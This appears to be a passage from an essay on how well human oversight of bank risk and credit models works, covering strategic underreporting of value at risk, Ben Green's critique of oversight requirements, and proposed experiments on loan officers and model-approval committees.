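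*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, found that after a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk more often in the following quarter. Turbulent markets could cause both, so the researchers also looked at the Basel penalties, which rise in steps with the number of past breaches. Because of these steps, a bank can gain much more from underreporting than another bank with a slightly different number of breaches. The pattern of underreporting was consistent with those incentives.

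These studies examine the figures banks reported but don't observe how people chose the models. A bank can underreport risk without falsifying any numbers. Suppose its analysts build five models in good faith, and the models' estimates of the default rate vary randomly around the true figure of 4%, typically by half a percentage point. If the errors are independent and the bank always picks the lowest estimate, it will report about 3.4% on average. Each model would pass a separate review because the bias comes from choosing among them.

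The evidence makes it less likely that JPMorgan's new VaR model and Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption about deposits were isolated cases. Banks underreported risk even with models that the German supervisor had certified. To detect this, a supervisor or validator has to ask which other models the bank tried and what figures they produced.

### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies require, because they don't reliably spot the algorithm's mistakes or know when to override it. He also argues that the requirement makes a flawed or controversial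 algorithm look acceptable. An agency can adopt it because a person will check the results, and when it does harm, the agency and the developer can blame that person. The policy then encourages a moral crumple zone, which would otherwise be an accident of bad design.

Supporters of oversight expect the opposite. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) reviews the case for it under the EU AI Act, including the claims that people can reduce bias and error and that assigning oversight to named people makes someone accountable. Both benefits are possible but depend on what the overseer can do. In the savings-bank experiment, a banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive but no more accurate, which lends some support to Green.

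Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The invented bank could adopt the part about evidence. If the head of consumer lending says that loan officers will catch the model's mistakes, the committee can ask her to prove it. Over a month, the validator could slip 100 files with deliberately wrong scores into the officers' normal work and withdraw them before any customer receives a decision. If the officers correct only 30, the committee should assume, when it judges the model, that about 70% of its mistakes will affect customers.

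It is less clear what would replace public approval at a private bank, which doesn't put its credit models to a vote and whose supervisor can examine only some of them. Without an outside check, Green's remedy relies heavily on the bank's own judgement, and the studies of capital models show how self-interest can distort that judgement. The experiments on loan evaluators also suggest that his first objection is too general, because some people do correct a model's mistakes under good conditions. That is a reason to test oversight in each setting before relying on it or abandoning it.

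### What carries over to committees

The experiments on individual loans are weak evidence of how well a committee decides whether to approve a model. A loan officer makes many similar decisions and may eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. A committee decides on a particular model once or twice a year, relying on a report that other people wrote. Its members also discuss the case and influence one another. They rarely find out whether they were right to reject a model, because the bank never uses the models they reject.

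Few studies have tested such committees directly, though an experiment would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could give groups of three bankers the same validation file, with a serious flaw hidden in it, and ask each group whether to approve the model. In half of the groups, the model's sponsor would be present and pressing for a quick decision. If 60% of the groups with a sponsor and 30% of the others approved the flawed model, about 42 groups of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. That would require roughly 250 people, far fewer than the Joint Research Centre recruited. A similar experiment could test whether committees are slower to retire a model that they approved themselves.

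Until someone runs such tests, a bank has to judge from indirect evidence which conditions help human oversight. The evidence is strongest for giving people more information, since they improved on models when they knew something extra about a borrower or could see that a model's reasons were inconsistent. Explanations alone are not enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had them. For a committee, the equivalent of knowing something extra about a borrower might be knowing about a planned product or a change in the law.

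There is less evidence on how time affects oversight. Tired loan officers added less to the AI's recommendations, and lenders during the pandemic had too few underwriters to review many more loans. Neither finding shows how many hours a committee needs, or whether more time with a validation report would change its decision.

Several studies show that self-interest distorts judgement, both in decisions about individual loans and in banks' estimates of their own risk. This is good evidence against letting the people who gain from a model choose it, but weaker evidence that independent reviewers will choose well, because none of the studies replaced reviewers who had a stake in the outcome with independent ones and measured the result.

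The power to refuse is the hardest condition to assess, because most of these experiments gave it to everyone. The slider experiment comes closest to testing it. Some of the lenders previously had to follow the recommended limit or ask a senior manager for permission to depart from it. Letting them depart from it more easily improved their results with the customers they knew most about, but worsened their results where they were competing for business. A bank that lets people overrule a model therefore also has to consider what they stand to gain from doing so.
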